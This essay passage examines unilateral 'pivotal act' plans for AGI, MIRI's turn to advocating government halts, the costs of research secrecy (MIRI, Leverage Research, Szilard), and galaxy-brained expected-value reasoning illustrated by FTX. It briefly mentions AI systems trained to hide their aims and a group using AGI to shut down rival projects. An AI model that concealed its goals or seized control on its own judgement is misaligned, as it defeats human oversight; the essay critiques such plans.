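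Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said he would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI. Since none existed, he thought the job would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it. He expected design by committee to go badly, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today.

Committees have a better record than this suggests. Almost every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Both tasks were easier than stopping AGI, though, because few countries had much to gain by refusing. Soares is probably right that a committee would be slow in an emergency, but that slowness would also help block a rash plan.

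Soares accepted that it would be wrong for a small group to decide humanity's future. He wanted the group to end the immediate danger and then pass the larger decisions to some fairer process. He was reassured that the serious alignment researchers he knew shared this aim, and he thought anyone competent enough to succeed would probably also be willing to give up control. But his view of those researchers is an insider's opinion of his colleagues, who might not be the ones in charge. His claim about competence is a guess, since solving a technical problem is no evidence of restraint. People have long gone wrong by seeking power in order to do good later.

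Bensinger estimated that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. A commenter who strongly disagreed with him gave planned pivotal acts roughly the same odds.

### The assumption that nobody else will act

The move from the second step of the argument to the third depends on the belief that the first group to build AGI is in a unique position. The second step is that someone has to stop the other projects. The third is that this group has to do it, which follows only if nobody else will.

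Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption about himself near the end of *AGI Ruin*. He writes that he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health declined. Twenty-one years after he entered the field, he was still the one writing the list, and he concluded that humanity had "only one gamepiece" able to write it. He also thought the field was making almost no real progress and that funders couldn't tell good work from bad without his help.

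His evidence was that nobody else had published such a list. He considered the possibility that some people understood the problems but couldn't write about them clearly, and doubted it. But people who disagreed with him about the problems would have had no reason to write his list, and people who agreed may have expected him to write it. The missing list is decent evidence that few people shared his exact views and wanted to publish them, but weak evidence that nobody else could do important work on the problem, for the same reason that his remark about the meteorite was weak evidence in 2010.

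Governments' actions since 2022 are a better test of the assumption. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March, and both surprised outsiders in the way Critch had hoped. By the end of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

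Wentworth noticed the change fairly early. In a later review of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his original comment. There was still no ban on developing more capable AI, and he didn't expect one, but over the past year the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping the work.

Some later decisions went the other way. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of the most capable models, no major power has halted it, and the leading companies continue to release stronger ones.

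The claim that nobody else will act at all was wrong. But the argument for acting alone requires only that nobody else will do *enough*, and that claim has not been refuted so far. It is easy to keep believing, though, because a believer can dismiss any new law as too weak. A supporter of acting alone should be able to say in advance what government action would change their mind.

Wentworth's own test case gave a mixed result too. Gain-of-function research became a public controversy after news came out in 2011 that virologists had made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. In early 2025, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reported that President Trump was about to ban such research by executive order, and that the scientists who defended it had lost their influence. The order he signed in May mainly restricted federal funding. Wain-Hobson,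 in *Caring, the problem within*, counts 13 years before anything changed, and notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

That counts against the view that governments never restrict dangerous research. But the change came from one country, after new leaders had taken over its main medical research agency, so it only weakly supports Critch's hope that evidence will persuade neutral outsiders. Thirteen years would also be far too slow for someone who expects AGI within five.

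The race has also changed. The 2022 argument depended on the first group to build AGI having time to act before anyone else caught up. By late 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, so a company that tried to shut the others down would probably face AI systems about as capable as its own. That lowers its chance of succeeding alone, whatever governments do.

### MIRI turns to governments

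MIRI used to keep much of its technical research secret, but it now campaigns publicly for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI gave two reasons for the change. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop this development for a very long time. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut the development down worldwide. It called this the most viable path and said that nothing less would prevent the destruction of humanity. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that without such an effort by governments, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely".

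MIRI now thinks that u in the comparison above is lower than it used to believe, and that h, though still low, is high enough to be worth working on. It has not accepted everything Critch said. If nobody can align an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, acting alone is hopeless whether or not the intention to do so also causes fear and racing, so someone at MIRI could consistently believe that a pivotal act would be right if it were possible.

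But MIRI has conceded the point that matters most for leverage, since its plan now depends on governments doing what advocates of acting alone assumed they would not do. An agreement among many states to stop AI development is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, although it is much more drastic than most supporters of regulation have in mind.

*AGI Ruin* had partly allowed for this by making an exception for a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. Readers still disagree about how much it allowed. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) argued that Yudkowsky meant only that powerful countries could not hold AGI off forever, and that a treaty would still help a great deal.

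Anyone proposing a halt would also have to answer the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch about who would monitor compliance and what would happen to countries that refused. He addressed enforcement openly in a 2023 article for *Time*, writing that governments should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by air strike. A treaty would give that decision to states instead of a company, but enforcing it could still lead to war.

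MIRI could be overestimating its leverage again, since it is a small non-profit trying to change the policy of the major powers. Another commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that many leading scientists now agree that the risk is real, but MIRI also needs them to agree that an indefinite worldwide stop is a better plan than working as hard as possible on alignment. The commenter thought other researchers were arguing the technical details more convincingly than MIRI.

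This kind of mistake is easier to survive than a failed pivotal act. If MIRI is wrong about the danger or the remedy, scientists can say so and governments can refuse to adopt the remedy, but a company preparing to act alone would not have to convince anyone outside it.

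## Secrecy and the loss of outside correction

A group preparing a pivotal act has an obvious reason to hide it, but people with far smaller plans can be secretive too. The researcher with the detection tool might estimate a 1% chance that, if she publishes her method, a careless company will use it to train an AI that hides its aims better. The loss would then be 50 points on the 100-point scale, so the expected loss from publishing is 0.5 points. She expects to gain only about 0.1 points from other people's criticism, so she keeps the method secret.

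Now suppose her method is only a fiftieth as important as she believes. The same leak would do 1 point of damage, and the expected loss from publishing falls to 0.01. The criticism keeps most of its value, because its main use would be to keep five people from spending two years on the project. It is worth ten times the expected loss. Her decision depends on how important she thinks her work is, and if she overestimates it, she will cut herself off from the people who could correct her.

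### How secrecy protects the estimate

Outsiders can't test work they can't see. If a secret project publishes nothing whether it is succeeding or failing, its silence provides none of the 23 bits of evidence the researcher needs.

Secrecy also makes critics easy to dismiss. Because they don't know what the project has found, insiders can answer any objection by saying that the critic lacks context. That is usually true, but it would be just as true if the project had found nothing.

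Insiders are a poor substitute for outside critics because they are selected for agreeing with the plan. Suppose a researcher has a plan that one in five qualified people would find convincing. She approaches twenty, and four join. Everyone on her team of five now believes in the plan, although most qualified people would reject it. The other sixteen might publish their objections if the project were open, but they have promised to keep it secret. She also has to decide whom to trust before showing them any details, so she will probably approach people who already agree with her.

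Secrecy also makes failure harder to notice. The makers of a secret tool can keep expecting people to use it once it is released, whereas publishing it would show them if nobody did.

### When information is dangerous

Some information is still dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, can also be dangerous because it may be all that a skilled team needs. Even discussing something already public can be risky, because an enemy can learn from the discussion which of many possible weapons is worth exploring.

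Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because they show an adversary that it is valuable. He lists the possible harms of openness without estimating how common they are or weighing them against its benefits. Someone can therefore use his categories to think of a danger, but not to justify keeping a particular secret.

The physicist Leo Szilard provides perhaps the best historical case for secrecy. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which one reaction releases neutrons that set off more, and he later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, he urged physicists in other countries to withhold results relevant to a chain reaction.

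At first the campaign failed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published two papers in *Nature* in the spring of 1939, reporting that fission releases extra neutrons and estimating how many. That April, two groups of German scientists wrote to their government about the possible uses of fission, and one group mentioned explosives. Germany's uranium project began the same year.

Szilard had more success in 1940. One kind of reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi's group found that graphite Szilard had obtained absorbed few enough neutrons to be a promising moderator. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and they didn't publish.

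Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. No published American figure contradicted his result. The German project relied instead on heavy water, most of which came from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged and bombed.

Historians disagree about how much the secret mattered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did identify the problem of impurities, and the army seems to have decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. The German project was also small, and by 1942 the army didn't expect it to produce a weapon in time to affect the war. The missing figure probably helped keep the Germans on a slower route, but it wasn't the only reason they didn't build a bomb. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that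 American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

Secrecy about graphite deprived Bothe of outside correction, and a secretive group deprives itself of correction in the same way. Szilard's side largely avoided this problem because Fermi was sceptical of much that Szilard said and other physicists in the project could repeat the measurement. In December 1942, Fermi's graphite reactor started up in Chicago and showed that graphite worked as a moderator. Few secret projects in AI strategy have such a clear test.

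### MIRI's private research

MIRI worried about a similar danger when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had begun new lines of research in 2017, hoping to find an alternative to the usual machine-learning methods as a foundation for AI, one that would make an AI's reasoning easier to understand and direct.

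Soares thought nobody could predict what else such research might make possible. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but does nothing to speed up other calculations, or probability theory, which later helped people invent modern machine learning. In the second case, publishing the research could bring dangerous AI closer.

He also expected secrecy to speed up the work. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time, and few outsiders had found MIRI's earlier theories useful. MIRI's researchers had reported shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. These reports are some evidence that secrecy made the work more comfortable, but they don't show that it improved the ideas.

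Together, the arguments about danger and usefulness are very hard to refute. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers had no use for MIRI's theories, and also that the theories might one day lead to more powerful AI. Both can be true, since probability theory was useless for recognising images for centuries before it became useful. But if both are true, neither outsiders' indifference nor a lack of practical results is strong evidence against the work's importance. Soares accepted that, for the time being, people would have to judge its value mostly by abstract argument.

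He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, on how far this caution could go. She recalled that before MIRI released logical induction, a theory about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, it had "paranoidly" checked that the theory wasn't dangerous. The theory involved only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would give MIRI less scientific feedback, make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and leave donors with less to judge it by. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of most of these drawbacks, but thought the research would still go faster overall.

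Some donors reacted quickly. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a reviewer who had given to MIRI for many years declined to do so again, citing its lack of disclosure and large budget. The following year, MIRI told supporters about the work it had written up but warned that this might not be representative of the whole. Large funders kept giving. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy and spent a little over $7.4 million on its public and private work combined.

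In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the research back.

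The research might have failed even without secrecy, since most attempts to replace the foundations of a technology do. MIRI also deserves credit for giving up after about three years and saying so publicly, when it could have kept raising money on hints about its secret results. But Soares couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the theory, in MIRI's execution or in the difficulty of the subject. Outside specialists who had read the work might have narrowed this down. Because outsiders can't examine the work, they can't learn much from its failure or check whether the results were ever dangerous enough to hide.

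Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017 as the secrecy was beginning, described its effects very differently from Soares. In a 2021 LessWrong post, she wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. They were supposed to go through an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because the discussion might make it arrive sooner. These are one former employee's recollections, and they mostly concern the period before the 2018 announcement. If they are accurate, the secrecy cut researchers off from some of their own colleagues as well as from outsiders.

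### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a non-profit that Geoff Anders founded in 2011, combined secrecy with even broader ambitions. Its published history (Leverage Research, 2023) describes its early work as partly a "stealth attempt" to start a cycle of human self-improvement. The researchers hoped to understand people well enough to improve themselves, which would make them better at understanding people, and so on. Anders and many of the staff also tried to practise *heroic responsibility*, which they took to mean accepting as much responsibility for the world's problems as possible. The project had about 45 members at its peak.

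From April 2012 to June 2019, the project restricted what its members could share. It didn't know how powerful such a cycle might become and feared misuse of the results. It looked for recruits who could persist despite outside opposition but were also comfortable with internal disagreement. Leverage Research now writes that the group's optimism came increasingly from internal sources, because the research seemed to be working and the people who tested its training seemed to be improving.

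In 2018 a new line of psychological research divided the teams. Some researchers appeared to be suffering ill effects, and Anders dissolved the project the following June. The organisation has since concluded that human self-improvement is broadly safe to study, partly because it is so difficult. In other words, the group hid its work for years partly because it overestimated how powerful the results might be, though it relaxed the restrictions as it learned more about the risks.

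Leverage Research counts disdain for conventional wisdom and a lack of public engagement among its mistakes. It also kept poor records, so staff had to rely on interviews, memories and more than forty old documents to write up its early research on mapping arguments. Researchers have a reason to write things down when they expect to publish.

Those points come from the organisation itself. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from 2021, makes more serious allegations. It alleges that members had to sign an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything, and that one person was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. It also alleges that the group aimed to take over the US or world government, and believed it was the only organisation with a real chance of saving the world. The author was a friend of several members but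 does not claim to have been a member. One commenter vouched for the author's good standing without endorsing the claims. Another asked to see the confidentiality agreement, since its wording would show whether former staff could criticise the organisation even in general terms.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a later account by Brennan, draws on interviews with ten people connected to Leverage Research and other groups around the rationalist community, the movement that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Brennan reports that research groups inside Leverage Research kept their work secret even from each other. The healthier groups therefore couldn't check the others, some of which became paranoid about sabotage. Brennan, who discloses personal ties to some of the interviewees, also found that groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, held up better than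 those that spent many hours examining each other's minds. That makes sense, because a failed launch is hard to explain away.

The organisation disputes some of these claims. In *Updates from Leverage Research*, Hesketh-Rowe (2021) praised the early project's thoughtfulness and good intentions, and in the comments described critical posts as misleading. Hesketh-Rowe joined in 2019 and so had not seen most of the events in question. In October 2021 a former researcher published an account of serious psychological harm. Leverage Research accepts that this person had negative experiences, but disputes much of the account. Its own inquiry found that people's experiences were generally positive, though an estimated three to five people had very negative ones. That estimate is less reliable than an independent one would be.

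The organisation has become more open since 2019. *Why is Leverage working on psychology?* gives Leverage's view that sharing its psychological research would do more good than harm, though this is hard to model in detail. Hesketh-Rowe announced plans to release some of the organisation's methods so that outsiders could test its hypotheses.

In 2021 Leverage Research also limited donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations, so that it wouldn't grow faster than the public's understanding of its work. The limit is a clever safeguard, because a secretive group with one rich supporter doesn't have to convince anyone else. But it exempts donors who share the organisation's outlook, and one such donor, the Thiel Foundation, agreed to give $135,000 a year.

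### Withheld models and outside testers

Outsiders can partly test some of what AI companies now keep secret. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to fix the flaws. Anthropic still published a *system card*, which describes a developer's tests of a model and how the model behaved. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published its findings.

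Outside testing works better for a secret model than for a secret idea, because testers can question a model for weeks without being able to copy it, but they can't assess an idea without learning it. MIRI would have had to trust any outside reviewer to keep its secrets permanently.

The correction companies get this way is incomplete. They write their own system cards, and they usually decide who tests a model before release and for how long. They also use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months, before telling the public much about them. The testers examine only the model. They may show that it can break into a computer network, but they don't test the company's belief that the world is safer if the company stays at the frontier. That belief is an estimate of the company's leverage, and the people who hold it have much to gain if it is true.

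### Keeping a secret without losing correction

Secrecy does less damage when a group hides only the part of its work that could do harm. The researcher could publish how often her tool catches a deceptive AI without explaining how it works. Companies could then say whether they would use such a tool, which would test one of the weakest assumptions in her plan.

An independent reviewer still has to see the hidden part of the work. The reviewer needs enough skill to judge the work, no stake in its success, and permission to tell funders that it isn't worth continuing. A funder should choose the reviewer, because the researcher would be tempted to pick someone who already agrees with her. If she says her idea is too dangerous to show to even one such person, funders should give that claim little weight, because nobody independent has checked it.

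She can also make failure easier to see. Before starting, she could write down what the tool should be able to do in six months and publish a *cryptographic hash* of the document, a short code that reveals practically nothing about the text but would no longer match if she changed a word. When she releases the document, anyone can confirm that she wrote it in advance. She has to promise at the outset to release it on a fixed date, because otherwise she could reveal only the predictions that came true.

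Secrecy should also expire unless someone renews it. Under MIRI's policy, whoever wanted to publish a result had to justify doing so. If that burden passed after a year to whoever wanted to keep the result private, that person would have to say what harm they still feared. Nuclear physicists did something similar during World War II, when *Physical Review* recorded when it received some sensitive papers, then published the papers in 1946. Confidentiality agreements should leave former staff free to say that a project is going badly, even if they can't say what the project is.

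None of this would necessarily tell the researcher about the two groups within a year of her result, since they may be keeping quiet too. But a funder who knew of all three projects could tell each one that others were close, without revealing who they were or how their methods worked. That alone would have lowered her estimate of her chance of being pivotal from 10% to 2%.

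## Arguments that could justify anything, and rules for resisting them

An outside reviewer could check the researcher's results, but the researcher also has to judge her own reasons for continuing. During two years of private work she will think of many, and some will be hard to refute. She may not notice if one of them is a galaxy-brained argument, because every step will look reasonable to her.

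In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes recognising such arguments by asking how easily someone could use the same style of argument to defend whatever they already wanted to do. If it would be easy, the style has low *galaxy-brain resistance*, and even a persuasive argument of that kind should carry little weight.

If a researcher could have made the same argument for any plan, it isn't evidence that this plan is good, just as praise from a chatbot that approves of everything isn't. Nor is it evidence against the plan, since people also defend good plans with bad arguments.

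### Four arguments for almost any plan

Several of Buterin's examples bear on leverage, including the argument from inevitability. An engineer offered a job making AI more capable can reason that somebody else would do the work anyway. That is often close to the truth, since many people are replaceable, but timing can still matter. If a thousand engineers each bring a dangerous system forward by one day, everyone else loses almost three years of preparation. An engineer who accepts the argument should also apply it to the good they hope to do in the job, because somebody else might have done that too.

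Appeals to vast long-term benefits are even more flexible. A one-in-a-trillion chance of helping 10²⁰ future people is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Someone can claim that chance for speeding AI up, because it might cure diseases, or for stopping it, because it might cause extinction, and nobody alive will be able to check the numbers in either case.

An employee who has come to distrust their company can argue, perhaps rightly, that they do more good by staying. But if they keep quiet now to preserve their influence, they can give the same reason next time, and go along with any number of bad decisions without ever using that influence. The argument is more credible from someone who has said in advance what would make them resign.

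People also argue for gathering power now to use it well later. An altruist and an egotist who both wanted to lead an AI company would both make money, win allies, avoid public quarrels and outmanoeuvre competitors. Both would say they wanted to benefit humanity, because saying so would help them recruit. They would behave differently only at the end, when the altruist would use the power for other people and the egotist wouldn't, and by then it might be too late to stop the egotist.

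Until that moment, supporters have almost no way to tell whether they are backing an egotist or an altruist. Success may even be evidence of egotism. If half of the people who start on this path are egotists, and egotists are twice as likely to reach the top because they have fewer scruples, two-thirds of those who get there will be egotists. The altruist can't rely on introspection either, since a self-deceived egotist would feel just as sincere.

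Asking people to accept outside limits on their power while it is still small can help distinguish egotists from altruists. An egotist has more to lose by agreeing, but an altruist who is very sure of their own judgement may resist just as hard, so a refusal doesn't prove bad intentions.

### Ten steps that each look likely

Suppose the researcher's case for secrecy needs ten things to be true, and each is 80% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Someone who checks the steps one at a time may object to none of them and so accept a conclusion that the argument gives little reason to believe.

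Small differences in the probability assigned to each step compound, as they did in the 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's chances. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 35%. At 70% per step, it is 3%. A researcher whose motivated reasoning adds ten percentage points to each step will roughly triple the final estimate.

The same multiplication can make a sound plan look hopeless. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the early stages has usually shown strengths that help in the later ones, so the estimated chance of passing each later stage should rise. A critic can also divide any plan into more and more steps until its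 chance of success looks tiny.

The conclusion may also be true for some other reason. If the researcher's tool would be useful even without the company's help, the company's agreement doesn't belong in the chain. Multiplying the probabilities is most informative for plans that need every step to succeed, as many secret plans do.

### Double or nothing

Someone who cares only about expected value will accept a low chance of success if the possible gain is large enough. In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen tested how far Sam Bankman-Fried would take this reasoning. Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

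In the Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Tyler Cowen proposed a bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, and the chance of survival by 0.51.

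| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but all of that value comes from a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and in the other 839 cases nothing is left.

Bankman-Fried had just told Cowen he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He added caveats, such as asking how anyone would know the bet was real, and never gave a plain yes. When Cowen suggested that taking the bet repeatedly would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

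Philosophers disagree about whether to accept such a bet when the odds are known for certain, which in practice they never are. If the true chance of winning is 49% rather than 51%, the expected value falls by 18% over ten rounds instead of rising by 22%. An error of two percentage points therefore decides whether the bet is worth taking, while ruin is almost certain either way. Karnofsky thought even 51 to 49 odds were too confident for ambitious work on AI.

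Under the *Kelly criterion*, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, a gambler who can choose the stake would bet only 2% of their wealth at these odds. A small donor can reasonably take bigger risks with money meant for charity, because other donors will still be there if the money is lost. This reasoning no longer applied to Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours described in 2022 as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and long-term projects.

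### What the collapse of FTX shows

FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026), customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. The appeals court found that he had told customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political contributions and investments.

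Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried treated his business as a version of Cowen's bet. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified that he would happily flip a coin that would destroy the world on one side and make it twice as good on the other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, saw the same attitude in how Bankman-Fried ran his companies and weighed the risk of getting caught. Bankman-Fried's lawyer told the court that he made decisions with "math in his head" and without malice. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), the prosecutor replied that, in that case, Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it.

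But Judge Kaplan also rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had acted out of altruism. Fortune (2024) reported the judge's view that Bankman-Fried wanted great political influence. A contributor to Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) doubted that trying to maximise utility explained FTX's collapse, and asked why anyone should judge a moral theory by people who fail to live up to it.

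MacAskill, who had advised FTX's charitable foundation, pointed to research on white-collar criminals suggesting that most don't weigh costs and benefits, or even think of what they are doing as fraud. Ryan Carey disagreed in the comments on spencerg's *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (2024). He noted that the other defendants had admitted knowing that what they did was wrong. He also quoted Bankman-Fried writing in 2012 that stealing might sometimes be justified in the abstract, but almost never was in practice because of consequences such as jail. Carey agreed that a detailed calculation was unlikely, and thought the main problem was that Bankman-Fried didn't take fixed moral limits very seriously.

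Carey's explanation fits the evidence best, but one case can't show how often expected-value reasoning leads to fraud, and most people who reason that way never steal anything. No one can be sure whether Bankman-Fried was an altruist misled by this reasoning or an ambitious man who found it useful. The $93 million or more that he gave to political causes could have served either altruism or ambition.

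Better arithmetic also might not have protected the customers. Another commenter in the same discussion, Jason, argued that an amoral person who did the sums properly might have chosen a safer amount of fraud, such as secretly investing 40% of deposits in ordinary stocks and bonds. Someone replied that this underestimated the danger of a bank run. An exchange with a rule against touching customers' money doesn't have to settle that question.

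Bankman-Fried's success also misled people who had once doubted him. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill recalls that several colleagues left Alameda in 2018, describing him as reckless and unwilling to accept a lower return, and expecting the firm to fail. When he became a billionaire, a number of them decided that they had been wrong or that he had matured. But if 1,000 people play Cowen's game with their own fortunes, about 35 will still be in it after five rounds, each 32 times richer through luck alone. Karnofsky has said that he too was becoming less cautious before the collapse, partly because people linked to FTX seemed to be doing well without much caution.

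### Limits that no argument can override

Buterin's main defence against clever reasoning is to have moral principles that override it. For instance, the researcher might decide never to deceive her funders, even when she has an argument for an exception.

Someone who cares only about results can also have good reason to adopt such rules. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that evolution has made people prone to believe that their own power would benefit everyone. Anyone who concludes that they should cheat to gain power for the common good should therefore distrust the conclusion.

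Suppose the researcher is tempted to break a promise in 1,000 cases, and doing so would really do good in 10 of them. She recognises nine of the ten, but also wrongly convinces herself in 99 (10%) of the other 990. She will then feel justified 108 times and be right in nine, or about 8%. Judging each case separately would beat a rule of always keeping promises only if the average benefit in the nine good cases was more than 11 times the average harm in the 99 bad ones.

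Someone who believes the fate of the world depends on her will say the benefit is far more than 11 times the harm. But that belief is the estimate she has most reason to doubt, so she shouldn't use it to decide whether the rule applies.

Fixed rules are also easier to follow than case-by-case decisions. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he tried for six months to become vegetarian by deciding at each meal, and kept ending up with a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded once he stopped reconsidering at every meal, but he evidently had no equally firm rule about customers' deposits.

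Two months before FTX fell, Karnofsky warned in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that maximising one thing means being ready to sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good they do, but they disagree about what it is and can't reliably define or measure it. Karnofsky imagined that 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory supported honesty and 20% thought it didn't. The community would still be unusually dishonest, and the other 80% might stop benefiting from honesty.

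He thought the movement mostly avoided this because its members were moderate, not because their ideas protected them. After the collapse he said he would make that part less reassuring. A commenter on the original post had objected that the strongest pressures already favour moderation, such as wanting to be liked, to live a normal life and not to embarrass the movement. That may be true of most members, which is also why general appeals to moderation are a weak safeguard. Cautious people will take them to heart, while a reckless person can always think of somebody more extreme and feel moderate by comparison. It is much harder to misjudge whether one has broken a specific rule, such as not lying to funders.

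### Salaries and friends

Buterin also recommends avoiding incentives that would distort one's reasoning. He advises would-be AI safety researchers not to work for a company that speeds up progress towards the most capable fully autonomous AI, and not to live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the people building it live and socialise.

FTX is a good example of the problem he has in mind. Some people were reassured that former critics of Bankman-Fried had gone on to work with his foundation or accept its grants. A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that this was worthless as evidence, because those people were moving closer to the money, while staying away hurt people personally and professionally.

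His advice about frontier companies is more controversial. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* says a job at such a company is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs might be extremely harmful. It lists the difficulty of thinking objectively as a drawback, and says employees must be willing to leave if they decide their work is doing harm.

Buterin's rule is simple to follow, and outsiders can see whether someone has broken it. 80,000 Hours instead expects employees to keep reassessing their work while their salary, shares and friendships all give them reasons to stay. But if everyone who worried about AI followed Buterin's rule, the companies would employ only people who didn't worry. How much harm that would do depends on how much leverage a worried employee has, and the person with the job offer is badly placed to estimate that. They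 could ask someone who has nothing to gain from the answer, and they could keep enough savings to be able to resign.

Staying away from AI companies doesn't remove every bad incentive. A researcher at a non-profit depends on donors, and some donors may give more when the danger sounds close.

### Conclusions that suit too well

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis recommends being suspicious when one option turns out to be best by two very different measures. His example is Oliver, who believes donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

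Lewis explains why we should be surprised if the best option for the arts is also the best for welfare, even if the two aims usually go together. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower, because elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance matters too, because many options are nearly as good as the best one for the arts, and one of them will probably have some other advantage that makes it better for welfare. Such a coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, when the two aims are very closely related, or when a few options are far better than the rest.

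The researcher should notice that the secrecy that seems best for the world also spares her from criticism. Someone who joins an AI company should notice that the job they think will do most to prevent a catastrophe is also the best paid. Both could still be right. A person might enjoy work because they are good at it, and being good at it is a reason to do it. The weaker claim that a well-paid job is also fairly useful is not suspicious.

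Lewis warns that people accused of bias can easily make the same accusation in return, and that a biased person may still be right. He suggests looking at the order in which people came to their views. Some people join an AI company before hearing the safety argument for joining, while others hear the argument first. If the first group finds the argument much more convincing, bias is a likely explanation for at least one group's view. Lewis also suspects himself of bias, admitting that his decision to stay in medicine probably wasn't based on the merits.

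### Methods that psychologists have tested

Telling people to be objective does very little to reduce bias. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Each side rated the study it agreed with as better and came away more convinced of its view. Telling people to be as unbiased as possible made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

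The researcher can easily use this method. When a test shows that her tool works, she can ask whether she would still think the test was well designed if the tool had failed.

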